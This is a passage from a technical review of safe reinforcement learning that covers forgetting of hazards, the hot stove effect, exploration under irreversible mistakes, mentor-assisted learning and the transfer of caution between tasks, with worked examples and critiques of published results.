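| Game | Reward with intrinsic fear | Catastrophes with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher | About the same |
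| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway | Learned the game, while the DQN earned nothing | Not the main comparison |

The best support for the claim about forgetting comes from the toy problems. In Freeway, the DQN never earned a reward in the few thousand episodes allowed, so the improvement shows faster learning rather than better memory. In Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent traded lives for points, which the small fear factor of 0.5 would have allowed.

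They also tried a simpler remedy, replaying catastrophic states more often when training the DQN, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They conclude that the agent needs a warning some distance before the catastrophe, though they don't report how often they replayed these states.

### Do newer methods remove the effect?

Designers still treat forgetting as a problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers so that its safety predictor doesn't forget earlier failures as violations become rare.

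Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that agents also return to hazards because they underestimate the cost. When an agent exceeds its budget, it looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. Suppose two actions both cost 5, and each estimate is 4 or 6 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 4 in three cases out of four, so it averages 4.5. This bias can occur even when the agent has forgotten nothing, and it appeared in both CPO and PID Lagrangian.

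Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. A stored state x adds to the extra cost of a state y according to

0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

which is 1 for an identical state and about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. The method adds up the values for the ten nearest stored states, takes the square root and normalises the result. It then adjusts the weight of this extra cost to avoid overestimating the danger. On Safety Gym and simulated walking tasks, with six seeds and 10 million steps, MICE had far fewer violations than earlier methods and similar or higher returns. Replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered returns, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3.

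This memory, which Gao and colleagues compare to people's vivid memories of frightening events, contains only unsafe states from the previous round of training. If a policy avoids a hazard for a whole round, the record of that hazard disappears. MICE therefore doesn't test whether an agent can remember a danger it met long ago.

Research on *continual learning*, in which an agent learns a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones, comes closer to this question. A common method is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which adds a penalty of

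(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the training loss. Here θᵢ is a weight of the network, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task and Fᵢ measures how important it was for that task. Important weights can change only at a high price. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found that PPO with EWC forgot less than CPO but violated safety heavily. Its authors therefore subtracted a penalty for cost from the reward, and named the result Safe EWC.

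*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. Every million steps, the robot lost a leg or got one back. The table gives averages over five seeds. Forgetting is the drop in reward when an earlier condition returns, as a share of the reward gained through learning.

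| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Safe EWC combined low cost with little forgetting, although its cost varied greatly between seeds. Experience replay, which mixes old data into each update, also forgot little, but it had learned much less in the first place. In a harder benchmark, a robot arm had to push objects without tipping a coffee mug. Safe EWC had less than half the cost of CPO, but it completed only 14% of attempts, compared with 85% for CPO.

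These results leave the question about hazards open, because Coursey and colleagues measured forgetting by reward or success, not cost. Forgetting the task can make a robot look safer, since a robot that has forgotten how to run doesn't break the speed limit. A direct test would track the probability of a known catastrophic action over long training, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong.

### The hot stove effect

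An agent can also make the opposite mistake and avoid something harmless for too long. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a path that always earns +1 and a ledge that earns +5 in 80% of tries and −10 in 20%, for an average of +2. The agent tries each once, then always takes whichever has the higher average so far.

If the first try on the ledge gives −10, the agent never goes back, so its estimate stays at −10. A first penalty on the second try lowers the average to −2.5, and a first penalty on the third lowers it to 0. Either is enough to drive the agent away. About 49% of agents (1 − 0.8³) therefore abandon the better option within three tries. An agent that overestimates the ledge keeps using it and corrects the error.

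Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. They showed that it biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options, even learners with no built-in dislike of risk. Some evidence for the effect comes from outside the laboratory. The research summary *Hot Stove Effect* cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin in which managers who had worked at firms in financial trouble later borrowed and invested less.

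The bias appears even if the learner only samples an option less after poor payoffs, rather than avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that samples an option with a true mean payoff of 0 twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten new payoffs dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12 ≈ 0.17. If they average −1, the one new payoff dilutes them much less, and the expected final average is −2/3. For normally distributed payoffs with standard deviation σ, the overall expected final average is −0.141σ, so the bias is larger when payoffs are more variable. It disappears only as the number of samples grows.

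Denrell also shows that perfect Bayesian reasoning removes the bias on average, but most individual learners still end up with an estimate that is too low.

Random exploration can correct an agent's mistaken avoidance of a safe action. With ε = 0.1, the agent on the path tries the ledge in 5% of steps. After a first result of −10, it needs at least three good results to bring the ledge's average reward above 1, which takes about 60 steps. When the hazard is real, the same random tries bring more penalties, but they also supply the data that keep a network from forgetting the hazard.

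Forgetting can help too. Denrell and March found that less reliable recall weakens the hot stove effect, but makes learners more likely to persist with options that truly are bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses "optimistic forgetting", which drops old data at regular intervals or when the return is low. This could free an agent from outdated caution, but the agent also uses that data to learn where the constraints are, so dropping it may remove the record of a real hazard.

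### Remembering the highest cost

Some hazards come and go. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) gives an example with two actions. Action a always earns +1. Action b earns +5 for 800 tries, then −10 for the next 800, then +5 again, and so on. Action b averages −2.5 in the long run, so a is better. But Q-learning with a constant learning rate of 0.25 never settles on a, because its estimate for b tracks the most recent run of rewards.

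Ignoring future reward, we can calculate how quickly different kinds of memory react if the agent keeps trying both actions, as in Ameloot's simulation.

| Memory | Penalties after 800 good results before b looks worse than a | Good results after the next 800 penalties before b looks better again |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.25 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of all results | 291 | 1,401, more than the run contains |
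| Highest cost ever observed | 1 | Never |

With the constant learning rate, five good results outweigh 800 penalties. The full average gets the order right only after hundreds of penalties.

The last row is a rule that Heger proposed in 1994. For each action in each state, the agent stores the highest cost it has ever observed,

W(s, a) ← max{ W(s, a), cost just observed }

and chooses the action with the lowest W. A quiet period can't lower the stored cost, so the hazard can't lure the agent back. The rule works only for costs. If the agent remembered the highest *reward*, it would store +5 for action b and keep choosing it.

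Ameloot's *A-learning* simplifies this to a yes-or-no flag. The agent observes features of the state, such as its position, and starts with every feature-action pair allowed. It picks any allowed action. If that action causes harm or leads to a state with no allowed actions, the agent permanently removes the pairs linking that action to the features it observed, and the task restarts. The second condition lets the agent learn to avoid dead ends as well as the hazard itself.

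On the twelve-cell grid, three moves lead into lava. An agent that observes its position removes each of these moves after one contact, so it touches lava at most three times in all of training. In general, each failure removes at least one combination of feature and action, so the number of failures can't exceed the number of features times the number of actions. Ameloot proves that the algorithm never removes any part of a completely safe policy, if one exists, and that the set of allowed combinations eventually stops changing. The agent can't tell when that has happened, however, because it may not have encountered a rare hazard yet.

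To get this guarantee, the agent gives up maximising reward, so the designer has to express goals as things to avoid, such as missing a deadline. The agent also never retries an action that has led to a penalty. One faulty sensor reading can therefore rule out a useful action forever, which makes the hot stove effect permanent. In the earlier example, the agent would abandon the ledge at the first penalty, although the ledge earns twice as much as the path on average. If every action carries some risk, the agent may eventually rule them all out.

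Ameloot suggests that one way to reintroduce reward is to use the flags to determine which actions are allowed and reward to choose among those actions. The flags would still have to be stored in a table or another permanent record, because a network trained to predict them could forget them, as it could any other estimate.

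## How can an agent explore when one mistake cannot be undone?

An agent that learns only from penalties has to encounter a hazard before it can learn to avoid it. If it can't recover from the hazard, it never gets to use what it learned. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent finds out how large the penalty is only after encountering the hazard.

Small risks also add up when an agent cannot restart. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster per step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

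### Why safety needs an assumption

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions with no information about which is which. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

If the agent picks the left action with probability p, it reaches Heaven with probability p when Heaven is on the left and 1 − p when Heaven is on the right. In at least one of these two worlds, its chance of reaching Heaven is at most 50%. More computation can't improve this, because the agent has observed nothing that would distinguish the worlds.

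To be sure of eventually finding the best behaviour, an agent has to keep experimenting as long as any untested action might be the best. If each experiment has a 1% chance of leading into an inescapable trap, the agent has a 0.7% chance of avoiding every trap over 500 experiments.

Experimenting less often only delays the trap, unless the agent almost stops experimenting. If it experiments at step t with probability 1/t, the expected number of experiments grows without limit, so it is certain to be trapped eventually, although it still has about an 87% chance of being free after a million steps. With probability 1/t², it makes only about 1.6 experiments in total on average, so it will probably avoid the traps but may never find the best action.

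Some theoretical guarantees don't account for irreversible mistakes. *Asymptotic optimality*, for example, compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell meets this standard, since all actions there are equally good.

A useful guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the usual ones into three groups:

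- **Every error is recoverable.** Someone resets the agent periodically, or the agent can always get from any state to any other.
- **The agent has prior knowledge.** It may know which actions are unsafe, or know one policy that is safe.
- **The agent can get help.** A person or another system shows it what to do.

With an unrecoverable hazard, only prior knowledge and help are available.

### Going only where there is a way back

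A system is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other. Most exploration algorithms assume this, but Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, note that it is rarely true of physical systems. A skier can enter a valley that has no lift, and a crashed helicopter can't fly home. Their agent explores only states from which it can probably return.

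The agent starts with a belief, which gives a probability to each way the environment might work. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy such that

E[ P(the agent reaches s₀ from s_T) ] ≥ δ

where s₀ is the home state, s_T is the agent's state when someone recalls it at a random time T, and the expectation is over the agent's belief. With δ = 0.9, the agent must have at least a 90% chance of getting home.

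The agent must use the same return policy in every world it considers possible. Suppose the way back is on the left in one world and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal. Both worlds have a way back, but the agent doesn't know which turn to take.

Averaging the possible worlds can also hide danger. For example, suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push opens the door with probability 0.5, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being locked in forever.

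Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding δ-safe policies is NP-hard in general. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. They build an environment where each move on the way home works only if a particular variable is true, so the agent has some chance of returning only if such a choice exists. Strictly, this shows only that it is hard to check whether a particular trip is safe, since staying at home is always a safe policy in this environment.

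Their practical algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It takes the averaged model and subtracts a correction for each uncertain move. If a move either always works, with probability q, or never works, the correction is 2q(1 − q). The algorithm then has two steps:

1. Find the best return policy and a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state.
2. Find the policy that explores most while keeping the overall lower bound at δ or above.

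If a return move has q = 0.8, the true chance of getting back is 0.8. In the averaged model, the agent needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, each with a correction of 0.32. The total correction is 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.4, so the lower bound on the chance of getting back is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The algorithm therefore overestimates the risk of failure by a factor of two (0.4 instead of 0.2), as Moldovan and Abbeel also observed in their grid worlds.

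#### Grid worlds and Mars

In these grid worlds, each square had a random height from 1 to 5. The agent could see the heights of neighbouring squares. It could always move down, but it could climb only one level at a time. Ordinary exploration algorithms often led the agent down into places it could not leave. With the safety constraint, the agent explored a larger share of the grids because it could keep going for longer.

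Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much this exploration reduced the height map's entropy, which measures uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of return, δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
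| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the other rovers learned more than twice as much. A rover with a constraint of 0.98 that used only the averaged model did as badly as the one with no constraint. The rover learned most at δ = 0.70, but that setting allows a 30% risk of losing the rover, which few operators would accept with a real one.

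The guarantee also applies to each plan separately, not to the whole mission, because the algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the current position as the new home. If a mission contained 20 independent plans, each with a 2% risk, the rover would have a 67% chance of completing them all without getting stuck. The guarantee depends on the initial belief, so the rover can still get stuck if that belief gives high probability to the wrong terrain.

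### Expanding a known safe region

Sometimes the agent knows where each move leads but not which places are safe. SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, starts from a small area known to be safe and expands it step by step. Wachi and Sui developed this approach into SNO-MDP, which first explores to find which places are safe and then tries to maximize reward within them.

Each state s has an unknown safety value g(s), and the agent must stay where this value is at least h. The methods assume that g is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent can therefore certify a state s before visiting it if some state s′ in the safe region satisfies

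l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

where l(s′) is a lower bound on the safety value of s′ and d is the distance between the two states.

Suppose a cell has a safety value of 0.8, the value can fall by at most 0.2 per step, and the threshold is 0.3. The value is at least 0.6 one step away and at least 0.4 two steps away, but it could be as low as 0.2 three steps away. The agent can therefore certify cells as safe up to two steps away. If it then measures 0.7 at one of these cells, it can certify cells up to two steps from that one. If it measures 0.45 instead, it can't certify any more cells from there, because the value could fall to 0.25 in one step.

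Measurements are noisy, so Wachi and Sui use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts each cell's value and a range of uncertainty. If the agent knows only that the first cell's value is between 0.65 and 0.95, it must assume the value is 0.65 and can certify as safe only cells one step away.

Because a certified cell may still be a dead end, SNO-MDP adds a cell only if the agent can reach it from the old safe region and return through certified cells, a condition called *returnability*. To find the cells that allow a return, the algorithm starts with the old region, adds every certified cell from which the agent can enter it in one move, and repeats this with the enlarged region until there are no more cells to add. This excludes a ledge that the agent can drop onto but not climb off, even if the ledge itself is safe.

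The limit L matters most. If the safety value can actually fall by 0.4 per step, a cell two steps from the starting cell could have a value of 0, and the agent would certify it as safe and walk into the hazard. If the designer raises L to 0.8 to allow for sudden cliffs, an agent at a cell with value 0.8 can't certify any neighbour and never moves. These methods therefore need some warning as the agent approaches a hazard, such as a steepening slope or the distance to the water in Island Navigation. The agent also never reaches a safe area if every path to it crosses cells it can't certify.

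### When to stop expanding

Certifying every safe cell takes time, and many of those cells may be useless for the task. Wachi and Sui therefore added Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety (ES²), a rule that the agent stops expanding the safe region if the best plan it can find leads towards the inside of that region.

Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 0.5 per step forever in a certified cell, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Staying there is worth 0.5/0.05 = 10. An uncertified cell lies four steps away, with no reward on the way. If that cell might give a reward of 1 per step, going there could be worth 0.95⁴ × 20 ≈ 16.3, so the agent should keep expanding the certified region. If the cell could give at most 0.6 per step, going there would be worth at most 9.8, and the agent can stop expanding without losing anything.

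This reasoning depends on repeatable rewards. In SNO-MDP, the reward depends only on the current cell, so the agent can collect it at every step. If the region contained only tokens that could each be collected once, staying there would be worth 0 once the agent had taken them all, and even a possible reward of 0.1 outside would be a reason to expand. An agent that had stopped expanding because it treated the tokens as repeatable would remain in an empty region.

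A designer could fix this by adding the remaining tokens to the state and rechecking the rule each time the agent collects one. The agent would also have to discard old reward measurements for cells it had emptied. It would still enter only certified cells, but it would return to the boundary whenever no tokens were left inside. Each further expansion depends on L and the uncertainty ranges being right, so once-only rewards create more chances for an error in either to cause harm.

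### A faster way to estimate safety

The computation time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for each cell and updates only the cells near a new measurement, so each update takes the same time however much data it already has.

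The agent goes to the most uncertain certified cell from which it might expand the region, takes measurements on the way and updates the region. Once uncertainty is low enough throughout the region, it starts pursuing reward. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure. They set δ to 0.05 in their experiments, so the guarantee allows the agent to enter an unsafe state in up to one run in 20, which is a lot if it cannot recover.

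The average also has limited precision because it mixes cells with different safety values. With the settings used for the 20 by 20 grid, the margin of error is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100. It cannot fall below 0.08, however many measurements the agent takes.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, including its early stopping rule. On a 20 by 20 grid with random rewards and safety values, both algorithms obtained similar rewards without violating the safety constraint. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations but much less computing time.

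The second test used a 40 by 40 grid based on real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe.

| Result on Martian terrain | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

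The reported number of certified states can't be right, because a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells and about a sixth of them were unsafe. The claim that CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states is therefore unreliable. Early stopping also deliberately leaves safe cells uncertified, so this count would favour CoLSAFE-MDP even if it were correct.

The difference in speed is more convincing, since it follows from how the two methods work. The single violation by SNO-MDP is hard to interpret because Murali and colleagues had to use different settings from the original study. The violation still shows that a method with a safety proof can fail in practice, and on Mars one failure could end the mission.

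### When moves can go wrong

SNO-MDP and CoLSAFE-MDP assume that every move succeeds. A rover that skids may aim for a certified cell and land in the one beside it. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, require three things before the agent aims for a new cell:

- **Immediate safety:** the cell's danger value is below the threshold.
- **Safe return:** from the cell, the agent can eventually get back to the old region without any chance of leaving the safe cells on the way.
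- **Safe arrival:** every cell where the agent might land instead is also safe and allows a return.

To check that the agent can return, the algorithm looks in each cell for a move that has some chance of progress toward home and no chance of landing outside the set of safe cells. It removes cells without such a move, then checks the rest again because they may have depended on the removed cells. On a finite grid, an agent in the remaining set is certain to get back eventually. If a move home works 35% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place, the agent needs about three attempts on average.

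Shinde and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground robot that had to reach a goal among danger zones. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.35 and otherwise slid diagonally to either side. They compared their method with GoOSE, a goal-directed successor to SafeMDP that assumes reliable moves. For a fair comparison, they let GoOSE check its next intended cell before each move.

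They also tested a version for continuous space, which drops the guarantee of a safe return because the sets are too hard to compute. In some runs, the robot could relax its safety margin by 1% whenever it found nowhere to go.

| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Entered a danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | GoOSE | 35% | 65% |
| Grid, 80 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
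| Continuous, 425 trials | GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed margin | 88.5% | 9.9% |

The grid result is strong evidence that ignoring random moves is dangerous. However, with zero failures in 80 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. In continuous space, the robot entered a danger zone in 7% to 10% of trials, which Shinde and colleagues attribute mainly to poor Gaussian process settings. The relaxed margin could shrink to 1.45 standard deviations. At that margin, a cell that barely passes has about a 7% chance of being unsafe, if the model's uncertainty is accurate.

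In another simulation, a robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any by more than about 18 degrees. Shinde and colleagues treated the unknown reaction of each container as random movement. Over 55 trials, the method that assumed reliable moves tipped a container too far 51% of the time, while their method did so 3.6% of the time. When their method assumed slightly more randomness, it didn't tip a container too far in any trial, but its success rate fell from 82% to 76%. They also ran the method on a real arm with two arrangements of weighted cans, and it reached the goal both times without tipping one over.

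The agent in these tests knew the probabilities of where each move would lead, or had a rough estimate of them. Learning them from scratch would bring back the original problem, since the agent would have to make moves without knowing where they might lead.

### Asking for help

An agent can explore without a safe starting region if someone can tell it what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that may ask a mentor before it acts. They first prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

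Suppose an agent keeps meeting new states, each with one safe and one fatal action. It can ask a mentor which action is safe, but the answer in one state doesn't help it choose in the next. Each time it guesses instead of asking, it has a 50% chance of dying, so it survives ten guesses about once in 1,000 attempts.

The agent can ask less often if answers carry over between similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. If the mentor chose an action in state s′, then taking that action in state s is at most L × distance(s, s′) worse than what the mentor would do in s. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

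1. Predict the mentor's action in the current state with a standard learning algorithm.
2. Among earlier states where the agent asked and the mentor chose that action, find the nearest one.
3. If the distance is greater than ε, ask the mentor and copy the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the predicted action, but sometimes ask at random to improve later predictions.

A wrong prediction in a familiar state can then do only limited harm. If L = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, it adds at most 0.005 to the chance of a catastrophe. The random questions limit how many wrong predictions the agent makes. For a run of T steps in which n numbers describe each state, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of errors then grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)), but ε shrinks faster, so the total added risk falls roughly as

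T^(−1/(2n+2))

A longer run is therefore safer overall, because the agent sets a stricter standard of familiarity from the start.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and that the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. If the mentor would have reached Heaven, an agent in Hell therefore falls short of the mentor even if it earns the most reward possible in Hell.

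However, the agent may need help for a very long time. The random questions alone take up this share of all steps:

| Numbers describing the state | 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the guarantee would be of little use with images unless the agent had a much simpler description of its situation. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that a set of earlier examples could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

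The result also requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two states are, because it won't ask for help if it mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one. The agent must also observe the full state and know in advance a limited set of policies that includes the mentor's. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks. Even then, the guarantee is only that the agent will match the mentor, so it may follow the mentor into a trap.

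An agent can sometimes do better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a result by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent's reward approaches the best possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. The result requires a finite number of states and a finite list of possible environments.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor could learn from harm that isn't fatal, as a person may become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't include this kind of experience.

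## Does caution learned in one task carry over to the next?

A warehouse robot may fetch different goods every day while the shelves it could hit stay in the same places. Methods that carry caution from one task to the next rely on the hazards staying the same when the goals change, so that an agent can learn about the hazards once and use that knowledge in every later task. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) assume that the tasks share the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and differ only in their rewards.

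The agent still causes harm in the first task. If it touches hazards 500 times in that task, and what it learns there prevents 100 contacts in each later one, it must complete six later tasks before total contacts are lower than if it had skipped the first.

### A survival value and a task value

Van Molle and colleagues split the Q-function into two parts, each with its own neural network:

Q(s, a) = Q_survival(s, a) + Q_task(s, a)

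Penalties from the environment update the agent's survival network, and rewards for the task update its task network. When the task changes, the agent keeps the survival network and trains a new task network.

The experiment uses the 11 by 11 collection grid. The agent starts on a random cell, and each of the other 120 cells may receive an obstacle (probability 0.15) or an item (probability 0.05), so a typical board has about 18 obstacles and 6 items. The agent first learns to collect items of one colour, then has to collect the other. Each item of the wanted colour gives +1, and collected items reappear elsewhere. An episode lasts 50 steps unless the agent crashes, which ends it early. Because the obstacles change places in every episode, the survival network must learn to recognise them by appearance rather than memorise their positions.

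Van Molle and colleagues compared three ways of training for the second colour:

| | Naive | Transfer | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network at the start | Random weights | Weights from the first task | Old survival network, new task network |
| First contents of the replay buffer | Random moves | Moves by the agent doing its old task | Moves chosen with the survival network |
| Exploration | Random moves among all actions | None: the agent follows its policy | Random moves among safe actions only |

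Training lasted 60,000 episodes, and the results are averages over nine random seeds. The naive agent did not converge in that time. The other two learned equally fast, though the decoupled agent's results varied more. The decoupled agent also survived longer, so it had more steps to collect items and earned a higher return. Van Molle and colleagues published these results as curves, without exact numbers.

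The methods differ in their networks, initial data and exploration, so the comparison does not show that the split alone made the agent safer. But the transfer agent made no random moves and still crashed more often, so safer exploration can't be the whole explanation. Catastrophic forgetting may be part of it, because the transfer agent had to adapt its only network to the new colour, while the decoupled agent's survival network stayed fixed. A decoupled agent that kept training its survival network would help to test this.

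### Why the two values may not add up

The total reward is the sum of penalties and task rewards, but the best total value may not equal the sum of the best values for each separately. Suppose an agent can go left or right, with no discounting. Going left earns a token worth 0.5 and ends the episode. Going right leads to a cell with two exits. One gives nothing, and the other gives a token worth 1 but leads through a danger zone with a penalty of 1.

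| First move | Best survival value | Best task value | Sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The survival value of going right is 0 because the agent could take the empty exit. The task value is 1 because it could take the token. It can't do both, so the true value is 0, but an agent that adds the two values gets 1 and goes right. This kind of error always overestimates an action's value, because the best result for two aims together can't exceed the sum of the best results for each.

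The sum is correct if both functions use the value of the same next action, the one with the highest total. But the survival function then depends on the current task and may be wrong for the next task.

The problem is probably small in the collection grid. No item lies on an obstacle, and a crash ends the collecting, so even an agent that maximized only the number of items it collected would avoid obstacles. The problem matters more if hazards recur and the task rewards a shortcut through them.

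### Successor features

A related method avoids this error by adding up values for one policy at a time. Van Molle and colleagues mention it as *successor features*, from work by Barreto and colleagues in 2016. The agent describes each step with a few numbers, such as yellow items taken, blue items taken and crashes. For each policy it has learned, it stores the expected discounted totals of these numbers, ψ(s, a). A new task is a set of weights w, and the value of an old policy in the new task is

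Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

Suppose one policy collects 1 blue item and crashes 0.1 times per episode on average, while another collects 5 blue items and crashes 0.3 times. The new task gives a reward of 1 for each blue item. With a crash penalty of 1, the policies are worth 0.9 and 4.7, so the second is better. With a penalty of 30, they are worth −2 and −4, so the first is better. The designer can change the penalty without retraining. In each state, the agent then picks the action with the highest value under any stored policy. But it may find no safe action if every stored policy leads through the hazard.

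These averages do not show how much the harm varies. A policy that touches a hazard 5 times in every episode has the same average as one that touches it 50 times in one episode out of ten. To make the transfer sensitive to risk, the agent can also store the covariances Σ of the totals and choose by

w · ψ − β wᵀΣw

where the second term is β times the variance of the return. With a penalty of 1 per contact, the variance is 0 for the steady policy and 225 for the other. At β = 0.02, the variable policy therefore loses 4.5 in value. The same Σ works for any new weights, so the agent's dislike of variable harm carries over as well. This works only if the agent can estimate Σ, which is difficult when the harm is rare. If a very bad episode occurs once in 1,000, an agent has a 61% chance of not seeing one in its first 500 episodes.

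### Finding actions that are bad for every goal

The split into survival and task values requires someone to label each reward as one or the other. Karimpanal and colleagues instead infer the hazards from tasks the agent has already solved. This is possible because walking into a wall is bad for every goal, while a turn that is wrong for some goals is right for others.

They define the *undesirability* of an action as the gap between its value and the value of the best action in that state. For each known task i, they divide this gap by the best value:

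wᵢ(s, a) = | ( Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′) ) / max Qᵢ(s, a′) |

The method then has four steps:

1. Multiply the average of the wᵢ by a consistency score, which is 1 if all tasks agree and close to 0 if one task dominates. The score is the entropy of the wᵢ after a softmax, which turns them into shares that add up to 1.
2. If the product exceeds a threshold t, mark the action as undesirable.
3. Give each marked action a *pseudo-reward* and every other action 0, and train a new Q-function, Q_P, on these numbers.
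4. In a new task, check each random exploratory action. If its Q_P is below the average for that state, replace it with probability 0.95 by a random action that is at or above the average.

Q_P can learn from whatever the agent does in its current task, so it needs no extra steps in the environment.

Karimpanal and colleagues derive the pseudo-reward by solving the Q-learning equation for the reward. If a task's Q-function is correct, the original reward must have been Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′). They calculate this for each known task and take a weighted average, with more weight on tasks where the action is more undesirable.

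#### A worked example

Their main test used a grid of 21 by 24 cells. Reaching the goal gives +1, bumping into an obstacle gives −1 and leaves the agent in place, and every other step gives −0.1. With γ = 0.95 and reliable moves, a cell n steps from the goal has a value of 3 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ − 2. A cell 20 steps from each of four known goals therefore has a value of −0.87 in every task.

Bumping into a wall there has a value of −1.82, so w is 1.10 in all four tasks. Multiplying w by the consistency score of 1 gives 1.10, well above the threshold of 0.35. The pseudo-reward is −1.82 − 0.95 × (−0.87) ≈ −1, the original penalty. A step away from a goal has a w of 0.13, so the method ignores it.

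The consistency score is most useful where the best value is close to 0. Nine steps from a goal, the best value is −0.01, and dividing by such a small number gives a harmless step away from that goal a w of about 20. If w is 0.13 in the other three tasks, the average w is about 5, but the consistency score is almost 0, so the method correctly leaves the action unmarked. If the step leads away from two goals that are both nine steps away, the score is 0.5 and the method wrongly marks the action. The pseudo-reward is then only about −0.1, so the mistake is milder than the average w of 10 suggests.

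#### How much harm the prior prevents

Karimpanal and colleagues call Q_P a *prior*, and its *correctness* C is the probability that it does not miss an unsafe action. If U of the |A| actions in a state are unsafe, and the agent uses the prior with probability ρ, they calculate that unsafe exploratory actions fall to this share of the ε-greedy level:

1 − ρ(|A|C − U) / (|A| − U)

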